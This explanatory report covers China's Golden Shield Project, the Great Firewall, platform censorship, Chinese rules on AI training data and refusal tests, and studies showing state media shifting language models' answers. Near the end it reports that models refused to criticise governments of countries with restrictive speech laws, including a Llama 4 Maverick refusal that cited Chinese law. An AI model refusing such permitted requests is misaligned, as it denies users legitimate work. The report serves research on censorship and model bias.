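# The Golden Shield Project and how Chinese censorship shapes AI training data

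## The Golden Shield Project, the Great Firewall and the censored Chinese web

The Golden Shield Project (金盾工程, *jīndùn gōngchéng*) is a nationwide programme of police information systems that China's Ministry of Public Security began in 1998. Many writers in English use the name interchangeably with the Great Firewall, the system that blocks or disrupts traffic between mainland China and foreign websites. Both belong to a larger set of controls over what people in China can read and publish online. These controls now also affect large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, because the models learn from text, much of it gathered from the web, and censorship affects which Chinese text is available there.

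### A police network

The Chinese state gave "golden" names to a dozen of its computerisation programmes, including Golden Customs for the customs offices, Golden Tax for the tax offices and Golden Shield for the police. Work on Golden Shield began in 1998, the system started operating in 2003, and a second phase of construction ended in 2008. State television put the cost of the first phase at 6.4 billion yuan.

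The Golden Shield's police databases, which do not themselves block websites, are fairly well documented. *China*, a research note by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada covering 2010 to early 2014, cites the ministry's own description of eight databases that police units across the country can search. They include basic population data, household registration, border entry and exit, road traffic and criminal investigations. In 2011 the state news agency reported that the network reached more than 70,000 local police stations, 99% of the total, and that banks ran about eight million identity checks a day through a shared link. Critics see the network as a surveillance system. The Laogai Research Foundation, a Washington group that studies Chinese labour camps, told the Board that the databases help police find and track dissidents.

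### Who runs the firewall

Accounts of how the two systems relate contradict each other. Some sources that the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada consulted use "Golden Shield" to mean only internet censorship. The New York Times treated the firewall as one component of the Shield, while The Economist described two separate systems. The China Project, in *Inside China's ever-evolving censorship apparatus*, states flatly that a police ministry bureau operates the firewall under the Golden Shield Project. Many people believe this, but the Chinese government has never officially claimed it.

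Academic work can also be unreliable. *The Golden Shield Project of China*, a 2019 conference paper by Chandel, Zang and colleagues, equates the Golden Shield with the Great Firewall in its first sentence but later calls the firewall a sub-system. It also dates the project's start to 1996 in one place and 1998 in another, and credits the project to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which became a commission only in 2018.

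The people and offices behind the firewall were largely separate from the police. Fang Binxing, the computer scientist whom Chinese internet users call the firewall's father, began work on it in 1999 as deputy chief engineer of the national internet emergency centre, according to *Fang Binxing and the Great Firewall* in The China Story. Within a year he was running the centre. In a 2011 interview with the state-owned Global Times, he confirmed that he had been head designer of key parts of the firewall. The newspaper said the firewall was launched in 1998 and came online in about 2003. The Golden Shield has the same dates, which probably explains much of the confusion between the two. Fang did work with the police ministry as a security adviser in 2007, the year he left the centre.

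The centre, usually known in English as CNCERT/CC, officially handles network emergencies. *China's Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization*, a 2018 analysis from Stanford's DigiChina, describes it as essentially the same organisation as the National Computer Network and Information Security Management Center, which develops tools for the firewall. The industry ministry supervised that organisation until 2018, when the Communist Party's plan for reforming Party and state institutions (*中共中央印发《深化党和国家机构改革方案》*, published by Xinhua) moved it under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and now also registers public AI services.

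In September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files leaked from Geedge Networks, a company with Fang as chief scientist, and MESA, a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* describes the Great Firewall as an umbrella term for several censorship systems, with CNCERT as the permanent government agency behind them and other organisations supplying technology under contract. *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*, by Human Rights in China, adds that Geedge had built provincial systems independent of the national one.

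There is therefore good evidence for CNCERT's role in the firewall and for the CAC's control of CNCERT's parent organisation since 2018. It is unclear how much the police ministry contributed to the firewall in money, requirements or daily operation. The evidence does not show that the Golden Shield "runs" the firewall.

### How the firewall blocks a page

Beijing does not explain its methods, so most of what outsiders know comes from experiments. Researchers can run these from abroad by sending a forbidden request into China and observing the response, because the filtering mostly works in both directions. *Network-Level Censorship*, by Batke and Edelson, brings together much of this research as part of a 2025 investigation for the magazine ChinaFile.

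China has blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia since 2015. When a reader in Shanghai tries to open the site, the request can fail at several points, and the censors often use more than one method to block the same site.

1. The reader's computer first needs the site's numerical address, called an IP address, and asks the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, for it. The query has to cross the border. Equipment there copies it to a "middlebox", a machine that compares the requested name with a blocklist and sends back a false address. The forged answer has a shorter way to travel, so it arrives first, and the reader's side ignores the true answer when it comes.
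2. If the reader has the right IP address from some other source, the connection may still run into IP blocking. The authorities load false routing information onto the gateways at the border, and routers then treat the foreign address as unreachable and drop the traffic. This needs no special hardware.
3. Traffic that survives both checks goes to further middleboxes for deep packet inspection. These look inside the request for the name of the site and, on unencrypted connections, the full address of the page. An address containing "falungong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, is enough for a match even on a site that China otherwise allows.
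4. On a match, the middlebox sends forged "reset" messages to both ends. Each computer takes the message as coming from the other and hangs up. For a minute or two afterwards the middlebox also cuts any new attempt to connect the same two machines.

*Mind the IP Gap* (2025), a study of DNS censorship, traces the documented use of forged DNS answers to 2002. Encryption forced the larger changes in filtering. Most websites now use HTTPS, which hides the page and its contents from anyone in between, and a 2017 study found no sign that China was filtering such traffic. But an HTTPS connection normally still sends the site's name unencrypted when it opens, and by 2019 the middleboxes were checking it. After engineers devised a way to encrypt the name as well, China blocked every connection that used it from mid-2020 onwards.

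Tests of 600 million domain names found about one million blocked through DNS, while keyword inspection blocked about 2.4 million in each month of testing in 2022 and 2023. The two lists only partly overlap. Batke and Edelson's best figure for IP blocking is from 2019, when nearly 40,000 of the top million sites were blocked. Counts limited to popular sites probably miss a lot. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) took 6.9 million domains from the leaked files and tested them from five locations. Of the domains they found censored, 93.7% were absent from the two lists that censorship researchers use most. Their figures cover several countries, so they do not give a new total for China.

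The firewall used to scan the text of web pages passing through it, but this was slow and often failed, and the authorities seem to have stopped. It now filters foreign material almost entirely by address.

### Censorship inside the border

Most of what people in China read and write online doesn't pass through the firewall, because it stays inside the country. Companies that run services such as Weibo and WeChat have to police the posts and messages on them. Batke and Edelson, in *Service-Level Censorship*, count a removal as censorship when the government has asked for it, formally or informally, and can punish a company that does not comply. A platform that deletes advertisements for its rivals under its own rules is therefore not censoring them in this sense.

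The law behind this is broad. CAC rules from 2020 list content that platforms must not carry and "negative" content that they must resist. Chinese regulations often call these categories illegal and unhealthy information (违法不良信息). Batke and Edelson reproduce both lists in *Meatspace*, which cover subversion and insults to "heroes and martyrs", but also gambling, defamation, ethnic hatred, gore and celebrity gossip. Pornography and gambling make up a significant share of what platforms remove, so a large volume of deleted text does not necessarily mean that much political content was deleted.

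Beijing issues orders on particular cases but no complete list of banned words, so companies have to guess what else to censor. Batke and Edelson argue that a complete list would give platforms an excuse for anything missing from it, whereas uncertainty pushes them to delete borderline content. Software screens content first. A worker at a large search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that "concentration camp" was sensitive only in combination with "Xinjiang". Frontline human reviewers then check more than 10,000 items a day each. The Open Technology Fund, in *A Silent Silencing Industry* (2025), counted more than 1.7 million job advertisements for censorship-related work between 2015 and 2022.

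But deletion is uneven. Blocklists differ between companies, and the political scientist Blake Miller found in Weibo's internal logs that platforms sometimes disobey censorship orders because they want to keep users engaged. When platforms do comply, the deletions can skew the text that remains. In August 2023 the authorities told platforms to delete encyclopedia entries, lyrics, videos and hashtags about a band called Slap, but allowed criticism of the band to stay up. Anyone who collected text about Slap from those platforms afterwards would have found a record skewed towards criticism. In mid-2023, official cremation statistics that showed a jump in deaths after the zero-COVID policy ended also began to disappear from government sites and social media.

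Censorship also deters people from writing some things in the first place. Platforms must register users under their real names, and since 2022 they have displayed location information drawn from users' IP addresses. The founder of a chat group is responsible for what its members post. Penalties range from a deleted account to police questioning, fines and occasionally prison. Most offenders never face the serious penalties, but nobody can be sure of avoiding them. Self-censorship leaves no deleted posts to count, so no one has a good measure of how much Chinese writing it prevents.

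The 2020 rules also require platforms to "actively present" Party doctrine and other approved material. Batke and Edelson describe companies that government agencies hire to post favourable comments.

Censorship on Chinese platforms affects the stock of Chinese text more than the firewall does, because a platform that deletes a post may remove the only copy. The firewall stops readers in China from reaching a foreign page but leaves the page online.

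### What a crawler can still collect

Chinese-language Wikipedia illustrates the difference between blocking a site and deleting its text. China has blocked Wikipedia in every language since 2019, so a reader in Shanghai cannot open the Chinese edition without a tool such as a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere. But the encyclopedia's servers are outside China, and its volunteers, many of them in Taiwan, Hong Kong and overseas, keep writing. Anyone abroad can read its long article on the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. A crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, can copy the article there, and Wikipedia's operator also offers the whole encyclopedia's text as a download. Because of the block, the encyclopedia probably has fewer mainland contributors and therefore less text, but its existing articles are not deleted. Entries in an encyclopedia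 hosted in Beijing lack that protection, as the order about Slap shows.

This fits the general pattern Batke and Edelson describe in *The Locknet Leaks Out*, in which the controls mostly target communication within China or across its border. That doesn't include two foreign computers exchanging a Chinese page.

A Chinese developer can still get foreign text despite the firewall by renting a server abroad or using a VPN. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Father of China's 'Great Firewall' is unrepentant* (2011) that Fang himself had six VPNs on his home computer, though he said he used them only to test the firewall. Blocking makes collection harder, and slow international links add to the difficulty. Researchers found in 2020 that traffic entering China had heavy delays and losses, while traffic leaving did not.

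Crawlers outside China also have difficulty collecting mainland text. The filters work in both directions, so a request from abroad for a mainland page can end in a connection reset if the page's address contains a banned word. At least one Chinese government site has become unreachable from outside China. A 2024 study found that 75% of Chinese social media apps required real-name registration from foreign users, which shut many of them out. Ordinary crawlers cannot collect content behind such a login.

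### From the censored web to a model

Developers build a language model in stages, and censorship can enter at each of them. They start with a training corpus, the collection of text from which the model learns. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model works through the corpus and learns to predict what comes next in a passage. It picks up grammar, facts and habits of phrasing this way, with nobody telling it which views to hold. Post-training follows: developers use chosen examples and feedback to shape how the model answers, including when it should refuse. The finished model then usually goes into an app, and the app may have a filter, separate software that checks questions and answers and blocks or deletes some of them. (Batke and Edelson call this live check "post-training", but AI researchers normally keep that word for the earlier stage.)

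Censorship can reach a model's answers by four routes:

- Text is missing because platforms deleted it or people never wrote it. This affects any developer who trains on Chinese text, in California as much as in Hangzhou.
- Official text is present in bulk. State media and government bodies publish a great deal, other sites reprint it, and a model in pre-training learns most readily from what it meets often. This too can affect developers anywhere.
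- Sources are closed to the developer, either in practice, because the firewall blocks them, or by rule, since Chinese standards bar blocked information from training data. Chinese-language Wikipedia falls here. A foreign company can use it freely.
- The developer shapes the answers on purpose, through post-training or an app filter. Post-training changes the model itself and goes wherever someone copies it. A filter stays with the service, so the same model can answer more freely on a server abroad.

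## China's rules for what may enter training data

China regulates AI through a patchwork of sectoral rules, technical standards and operational requirements, according to MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, and has no general AI law. The main rules for training data are a 2023 regulation that sets general duties and a group of standards that specify sample sizes and pass marks for meeting them.

### The 2023 regulation

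The CAC and six other central government agencies, including the Ministry of Public Security, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. The regulation took effect on 15 August. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official set of public virtues. It also bans content that incites subversion, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

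*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) lists the procedural duties. A company must complete a security assessment before it opens a service to the public, register its algorithms, ensure its training data are lawful, and prevent illegal output by screening and retraining its models. Article 17 requires the assessment and registration only for services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover any general chatbot.

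Registration is formally a filing with the CAC, but in practice it works as permission to launch. The CAC counted 238 services that registered in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to the Central European Institute of Asian Studies' *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026).

### A "recommended" standard

The numbers are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI, better known as GB/T 45654-2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) issued it in April 2025, and it came into force on 1 November.

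The "GB" in GB/T 45654 marks it as a national standard, and the "T" means it is recommended. In a guide for companies, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) contrasts it with the standard for labelling AI-generated content, which has no "T" and is mandatory. But one stated purpose of GB/T 45654 is to support registration, which is compulsory for the services the standard mainly targets.

The standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from February 2024 by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. It is usually cited as TC260-003. Under that document, a company applying for registration had to submit an assessment report signed by at least three responsible people, including its legal representative. The company could assess itself or hire someone else, and it could use a different method if it proved that method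 equally effective. CEIAS concludes that the standards are "not merely advisory", which seems right because a company may depart from them but would have to explain why to the regulator that controls its launch.

### From a website to a training corpus

The procedure starts with the source, which can be a website's domain name, a supplier of data or a ready-made open dataset.

1. Before collecting from a source, the developer checks a random sample of it. People can do this by reading, or software can do it with keywords or a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. If more than 5% of the content is illegal and unhealthy information, the developer must not collect from that source.
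2. After collection, the developer samples the data again and applies the same limit. Data from a source that fails at this point must stay out of training.
3. The developer then filters everything that remains, again with keywords, classifiers and manual checks, to remove individual items.
4. An appendix gives a reference test for the result. People examine at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and must find at least 96% of them clean. Software examines at least 10% of the data and must find at least 98% clean.

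Suppose a developer samples 1,000 pages from a web forum with a million. If the check flags 60 of them (6%), the developer has to leave out the whole forum, including about 940,000 unobjectionable pages. If it flags 40 (4%), the developer may collect the forum but should then filter out the flagged material, perhaps 40,000 pages. In the later manual test of 4,000 text items from the whole corpus, at most 160 may fail.

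The source rule can therefore remove far more harmless text than banned text. The final test, however, is fairly loose. In a corpus of 100 million pages, a 98% pass mark allows two million flagged pages. A sample of 4,000 pages will usually contain nothing about a subject that takes up one page in 100,000. So a corpus can pass with a good deal of politically sensitive writing still in it, or with none, depending mostly on how each company builds its filter.

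The standard also covers where data come from. Developers need several sources for each language and must combine any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard gives no ratio. "Foreign" means anything from outside the mainland, including text from Hong Kong and Taiwan. An early draft from October 2023 required a mix of domestic and foreign sources, but since February 2024 the rule has applied only where a developer needs foreign data. A corpus with no foreign data can pass the reference test.

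A companion standard, GB/T 45652, covers record-keeping for pre-training and fine-tuning data. Under its 2024 draft from SAMR and SAC, also titled *Cybersecurity Technology*, developers would have to attach a source to every item, such as a web page's address, check each item for risky content and record the result. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the version adopted in April 2025 keeps the duty to add source information. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. Such records would let an inspector trace a passage back to the website it came from.

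### What counts as illegal and unhealthy

TC260-003 took the term from the CAC's 2020 rules for platforms, and so carried the categories of platform censorship over into AI training. GB/T 45654 explains the term through its own list of 29 risks in four groups:

- Eight risks come under violations of core socialist values. They include inciting subversion, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and "false and harmful information", and end with anything else that the law prohibits.
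- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial, including copyright infringement and leaked trade secrets.
- Seven concern the rights of individuals, such as privacy, reputation and the use of someone's likeness.

Developers in Europe or the United States would recognize most of these categories. A source can fail the 5% test because it contains too many pirated novels or too much personal data, so a high rejection rate does not necessarily indicate political censorship. The political categories are few but can be interpreted broadly. Harm to the national image, which the standard does not define further, could cover almost any critical reporting about China.

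Companies have to turn these categories into search terms. The reference method calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week, with at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides how to divide the other 7,500 or more. The libraries are not public, but CEIAS infers that they most likely include the names of top leaders, Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan. This is plausible given what platforms already censor.

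Like the platforms, AI companies have to guess at the terms. A cautious company has reason to filter more than the standard requires, especially since the standard sets no limit on how much harmless text a filter may remove from training data.

### The clause on blocked information

For a time, the rules also tied training data directly to network blocking. The October 2023 draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), banned the use of any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. As an example, a note cited Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, which then allowed the authorities to order companies to delete prohibited information and to have it blocked when it came from abroad.

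TC260 kept the ban in the February 2024 document and widened its basis. It now referred to information blocked under "laws, regulations, and policy documents" and dropped the note about Article 50.

The draft national standard published less than three months later, on 17 May 2024 (SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2024), has no such ban in its section on training data, and neither does the final standard, GB/T 45654. The drafters gave no reason in either text.

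This could change how developers treat Chinese-language Wikipedia. Under TC260-003, they had grounds to exclude the entire site because China blocks it. Under GB/T 45654, it would go through the same test as any other source. It might well stay under the 5% limit, since most of an encyclopedia is about subjects such as chemistry, football and railway stations. The filter would then remove its article on the Tiananmen crackdown.

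Developers may still be barred from using blocked sites, because GB/T 45654 does not override other laws and the ban could remain in another rule. The draft of the companion data standard does not include the ban among its requirements, but the final text may differ. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had found no public copy of the final text when they published an English version of the draft in November 2025.

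### How the standard shapes the model's answers

The same standard also covers post-training. During training, developers must treat the safety of a model's output as one of the main measures of its quality. The standard suggests "safety annotation", in which people label example questions and answers so that the model can learn which responses are acceptable. The labelling rules should cover all 29 data risks plus two more, serious inaccuracy and unhelpfulness in sensitive fields such as medicine. At least one reviewer must approve each labelled item, and nobody may review an item they labelled.

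Developers can also optimise a model on a bank of questions known to produce risky answers, then test it again. For the formal assessment they need three banks, which they should update every month:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
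| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With samples of 300 questions, a model may answer at most 15 of the questions it should refuse and refuse at most 15 of those it should answer. The first test is done twice, once with human checkers and once with software.

The third bank has to include questions about China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refuses to discuss the Chinese government at all would fail. The developer therefore has to teach the model to give acceptable answers about Chinese politics, which takes more work than teaching it to decline. CEIAS points out a large loophole: companies most likely write these questions themselves, so a model can pass by answering easy ones and still refuse many reasonable questions on neighbouring subjects.

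The standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. To meet the 90% mark, a company therefore has to change the model itself, through its training data or in post-training, rather than just put an app filter in front of it.

Apart from the rules on training data, services must scan what users type and suspend anyone who repeatedly enters banned material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, while the final standard lets each company set and announce its own. For models that run on a phone or other device, the standard requires a built-in module that checks output against a keyword library and updates the library when the device goes online.

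### Who wrote the rules and who enforces them

Two of the organisations that drafted these rules have ties to the older system of internet control. They are CNCERT/CC, the emergency centre closely tied to the Great Firewall, and the Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security, the ministry behind the Golden Shield. Leading developers also helped to write the rules that they now have to follow, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, the cloud arm of the company that makes the Qwen models. Several universities are listed as drafters too. The list does not identify who wrote which clause, so it does not prove that the police or the firewall's operators set the political categories.

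There is little evidence that the authorities enforce the data rules. The best-known case comes from a three-month campaign against the "abuse of AI technology", which the CAC began on 30 April 2025. Its first phase included "source governance" of the technology, in Wininger's translation (*China Launches Special Campaign*). By 20 June the authorities had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 items of content, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). Those figures mainly reflect problems such as face-swapping, voice-cloning and missing labels, and do not measure how many companies changed their training data.

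Pan and Xu quote a CAC report that the developer Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict standards for web crawling. The regulator was describing the success of its own campaign, and the quoted passage doesn't identify the sources or connect them with politics. It does mention politics when describing how the security company 360 and another firm improved their filters to block politically sensitive and pornographic content. The Baichuan case is therefore evidence that the CAC takes an interest in crawling, but weak evidence that it made a company remove political text.

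Checks on models' answers seem to be more common than checks on training data. Pan and Xu also cite the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which reported that CAC teams audited models with a strong focus on their answers to politically sensitive questions. This makes practical sense because an official can test a chatbot by typing questions into it, while inspecting training data depends heavily on the company's own records.

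CSET's translators of GB/T 45654 write in the introduction to their English version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), that it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. Their examples of the added detail are about personal information and copyright, where a developer may need permission from vast numbers of people. The doubt may apply less strongly to political filtering, because it requires no such permission and companies already have long experience of it.

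### Changes in 2026

Much of the new rule-making in 2026 was about uses of AI rather than training data. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* lists measures on AI agents, companion chatbots, synthetic media and labelling.

The CAC continued its campaigns with a four-month drive announced on 30 April, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, but it would also examine whether large models had registered and how their safety reviews worked. In September the regulator said that the services Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had "tightened review of training and output content", according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator gave no details of what they had removed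 from training.

On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, a separate agency that promotes the use of data in the economy, published draft opinions on data rules for AI. Xinhua reported that the draft's twelve measures would apply China's system of data property rights to AI and encourage companies to pay for data. The draft appears aimed mainly at giving developers more lawful training data.

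It also has a clause on output. AI companies should take "reasonable and necessary" measures against content that the law bans, and their models should not go against mainstream values, according to a report on the news portal Sina. A company that has followed the law and taken such measures could cite this to reduce or avoid liability. If the clause survives the public consultation, companies may have another reason to follow GB/T 45654, because records of its tests would help them show what measures they took.

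## What Chinese-language training data contains

China's data rules do not apply to American developers, so their models are a useful test of how far censorship and propaganda spread through the web alone.

### Common Crawl and CulturaX

Many developers start from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. Each month its operator picks addresses roughly at random from a much larger database and downloads the pages. By February 2024 the archive held text from more than 250 billion pages, collected over 17 years. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) report in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the archive and Meta used it for Llama. They also searched it for 326 sites known to follow Chinese information controls, including government and state media sites, and found text from 325.

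CulturaX is a cleaned version of this material with most duplicates removed. It contains 6.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 167 languages, and about 189 million of its documents are in Chinese. Researchers can search all of it, unlike the corpora used to train ChatGPT or Claude.

### Matching web pages to state media

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., Nature, 2026) reports a search of CulturaX for state-coordinated media, the paper's term for news text that the Chinese state scripted or selected. The search compared CulturaX with two collections. The first contains about 530,000 articles from Chinese newspapers, published from 2012 to 2022, that a statistical method from earlier research identified as printed from government scripts. The second contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political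 thought. Alibaba, the company behind Qwen, developed the app, reportedly with the Party's Publicity Department.

To find matches, software lists every run of five consecutive words in each document and compares the lists. The resulting score, called cosine similarity, goes from 0 (no runs in common) to 1 (the same runs in the same proportions). The team counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Two documents of equal length reach 0.2 when they share about a fifth of their runs. A copied article can score this low because a crawled page often carries advertisements and bits of other articles too. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

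About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state text. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate. For pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

When the team searched for text from state media and Chinese-language Wikipedia in the same way, they found 12 times as many documents matching state media. The paper also gives a ratio of 41, but that comparison is less fair because it counts state media by matching text and Wikipedia by web address. The ratio is probably lower when both are counted by text because the search also finds copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites.

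Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The ten sites with the most matches include the central government's, but also those of a biotech company, a machinery manufacturer and a publisher of online fiction. Most matching pages contain a copied passage or standard official phrases that have spread across the Chinese internet, rather than a full reprint. A developer who excluded Xinhua and the People's Daily would therefore keep out little of this text.

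The true share is probably higher than 1.64%. The two collections cover only some of the ways the state intervenes in the news and capture almost none of its indirect influence on what other people write. The team also compared a sample of CulturaX with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and nearly 90,000 transcripts of the main evening news on state television. The match rates were consistently higher, though those outlets also carry a lot of unscripted material.

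### Traces in commercial models

Developers of commercial models keep their corpora secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of the training data in the models' output. A language model can reproduce a small part of its training text, mostly passages repeated many times. The team picked 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. The state phrases are strings of Party slogans such as the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds". Many of the others are website boilerplate, such as notices that reposting an article does not mean endorsing it.

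Each model received the first ten words of a phrase and had to continue it. The team counted the phrase as memorised if less than 40% of the characters in the model's ending had to be changed to match the real one. In January 2025 they tested GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for ordinary phrases. With a 20% limit, the rate was about half as high.

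The team checked whether the slogans were easier to guess than ordinary phrases and found that they were harder to predict from the language alone. In a sample of CulturaX, 44% of the ordinary phrases had openings with only one continuation, compared with 6% of the state phrases. A model can learn a slogan from almost any source, so reciting one is weak evidence that it learned from whole articles. But the models could also recite some short passages picked at random from heavily reprinted scripted articles, which makes it more likely that they learned from whole articles.

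These five models are now several generations old. For a companion website, the team repeated the test on ten newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max. According to *Memorization Evidence*, the site's results page, newer and larger models have memorised more. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models were explicitly told to continue the text without comment, and they could write four times as much. The scoring also now accepts a match anywhere in the answer.

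### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pre-training on Chinese documents. They did this separately with three kinds of text:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
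- ordinary Chinese web pages from CulturaX, with anything resembling state-coordinated media taken out

Each version then went through the same short post-training, almost all of it in English, so that it could answer questions. The team asked each version 144 questions about China, in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China.

After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text shifted answers the same way, but less. Scripted and unscripted news come from the same controlled press and cover similar subjects, so the gap between them suggests that the wording of the scripts had an effect beyond that of Chinese news in general.

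As an example, the team asked the models "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese after 64,000 training documents of each kind.

| Extra training text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy, and its socialist system fully reflects "people's democracy" |
| Unscripted news from controlled newspapers | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
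| Ordinary web pages | Yes, and the Communist Party leads the government |

Some answers fit the pattern less clearly. The model trained on ordinary web pages also answered yes when asked whether local elections in China are fair, and added that China has a multi-party system. The model trained on unscripted news gave the most critical answer of the four.

The effect was strongest for questions in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, which share some characters with Chinese. English answers shifted somewhat too. The team got similar results with the newer Llama 3.1.

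The size of the effect in a commercial model is hard to estimate. The team trained Llama on the scripted articles last, and later text tends to influence a model more, whereas a commercial developer mixes such articles into trillions of words of other material. Post-training also matters, since the effect shrank when the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese. The experiment is good evidence that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but much weaker evidence of how far it has shifted those of ChatGPT or Claude.

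### The same question in Chinese and English

Models draw more heavily on text in the language of the question. If Chinese state media has influenced American models, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 in late 2023 with questions about leaders, institutions and political systems. They translated the answers so that the nine human judges could not tell the original language. For questions about China, the judges found the Chinese-language answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

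The team then used language models to judge more answers, and checked a sample of the verdicts against human ones. The judge models rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's larger model showed the bigger gap. The pattern also held for questions about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In the 2026 replication, every newer model still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English.

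One weakness of this comparison is that people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, for reasons that have nothing to do with scripts. The researchers accept that each of their studies, taken alone, could have a more innocent explanation, but argue that state media control best fits all of them together. The Llama experiment best addresses this weakness because its three kinds of text were all in Chinese.

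The study also covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. The less free a country's press, the more using its national language instead of English tended to produce answers favourable to its government. With newer models, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, which is very strong. This is only a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from the rest in many other ways.

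American models may also pick up a country's restrictions from foreign reporting about them. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body, asked ten models from six companies, including DeepSeek, to criticise various governments. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about freer countries. In one refusal, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave as a reason that criticising leaders could be illegal in China, which a model can learn as easily from foreign newspapers as from Chinese ones.

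Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional. In their account, the state floods its own media for a domestic audience and leaves the articles free to read, and crawlers collect them. The researchers worry that governments will now start to influence training data on purpose.

### Missing text

Deleted and unwritten text is much harder to study, because there is no text to match. Researchers have mostly compared text written under censorship with uncensored text on the same subjects.

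In an early study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts compared Chinese-language Wikipedia with Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia that reviews every edit before publication and had about 16 times as many entries at the time. Baike had no page on the "June 4th Incident", a common Chinese name for the 1989 crackdown, or on the activists Chen Guangcheng and Wu'erkaixi. When the researchers tried to create some of the missing pages, the site returned an error.

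Yang and Roberts then examined word embeddings, a forerunner of today's language models. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers (300 in this study), and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They trained embeddings on each encyclopedia and scored words such as "election" by their average similarity to a set of positive words minus their average similarity to a set of negative ones. Words about democracy scored about half a standard deviation lower in the Baike embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones, and words about the Communist Party scored more than one standard deviation higher. "Freedom" scored lower in the Baike embeddings when the comparison words were about stability and chaos, but not when they came from a general list of good and bad words.

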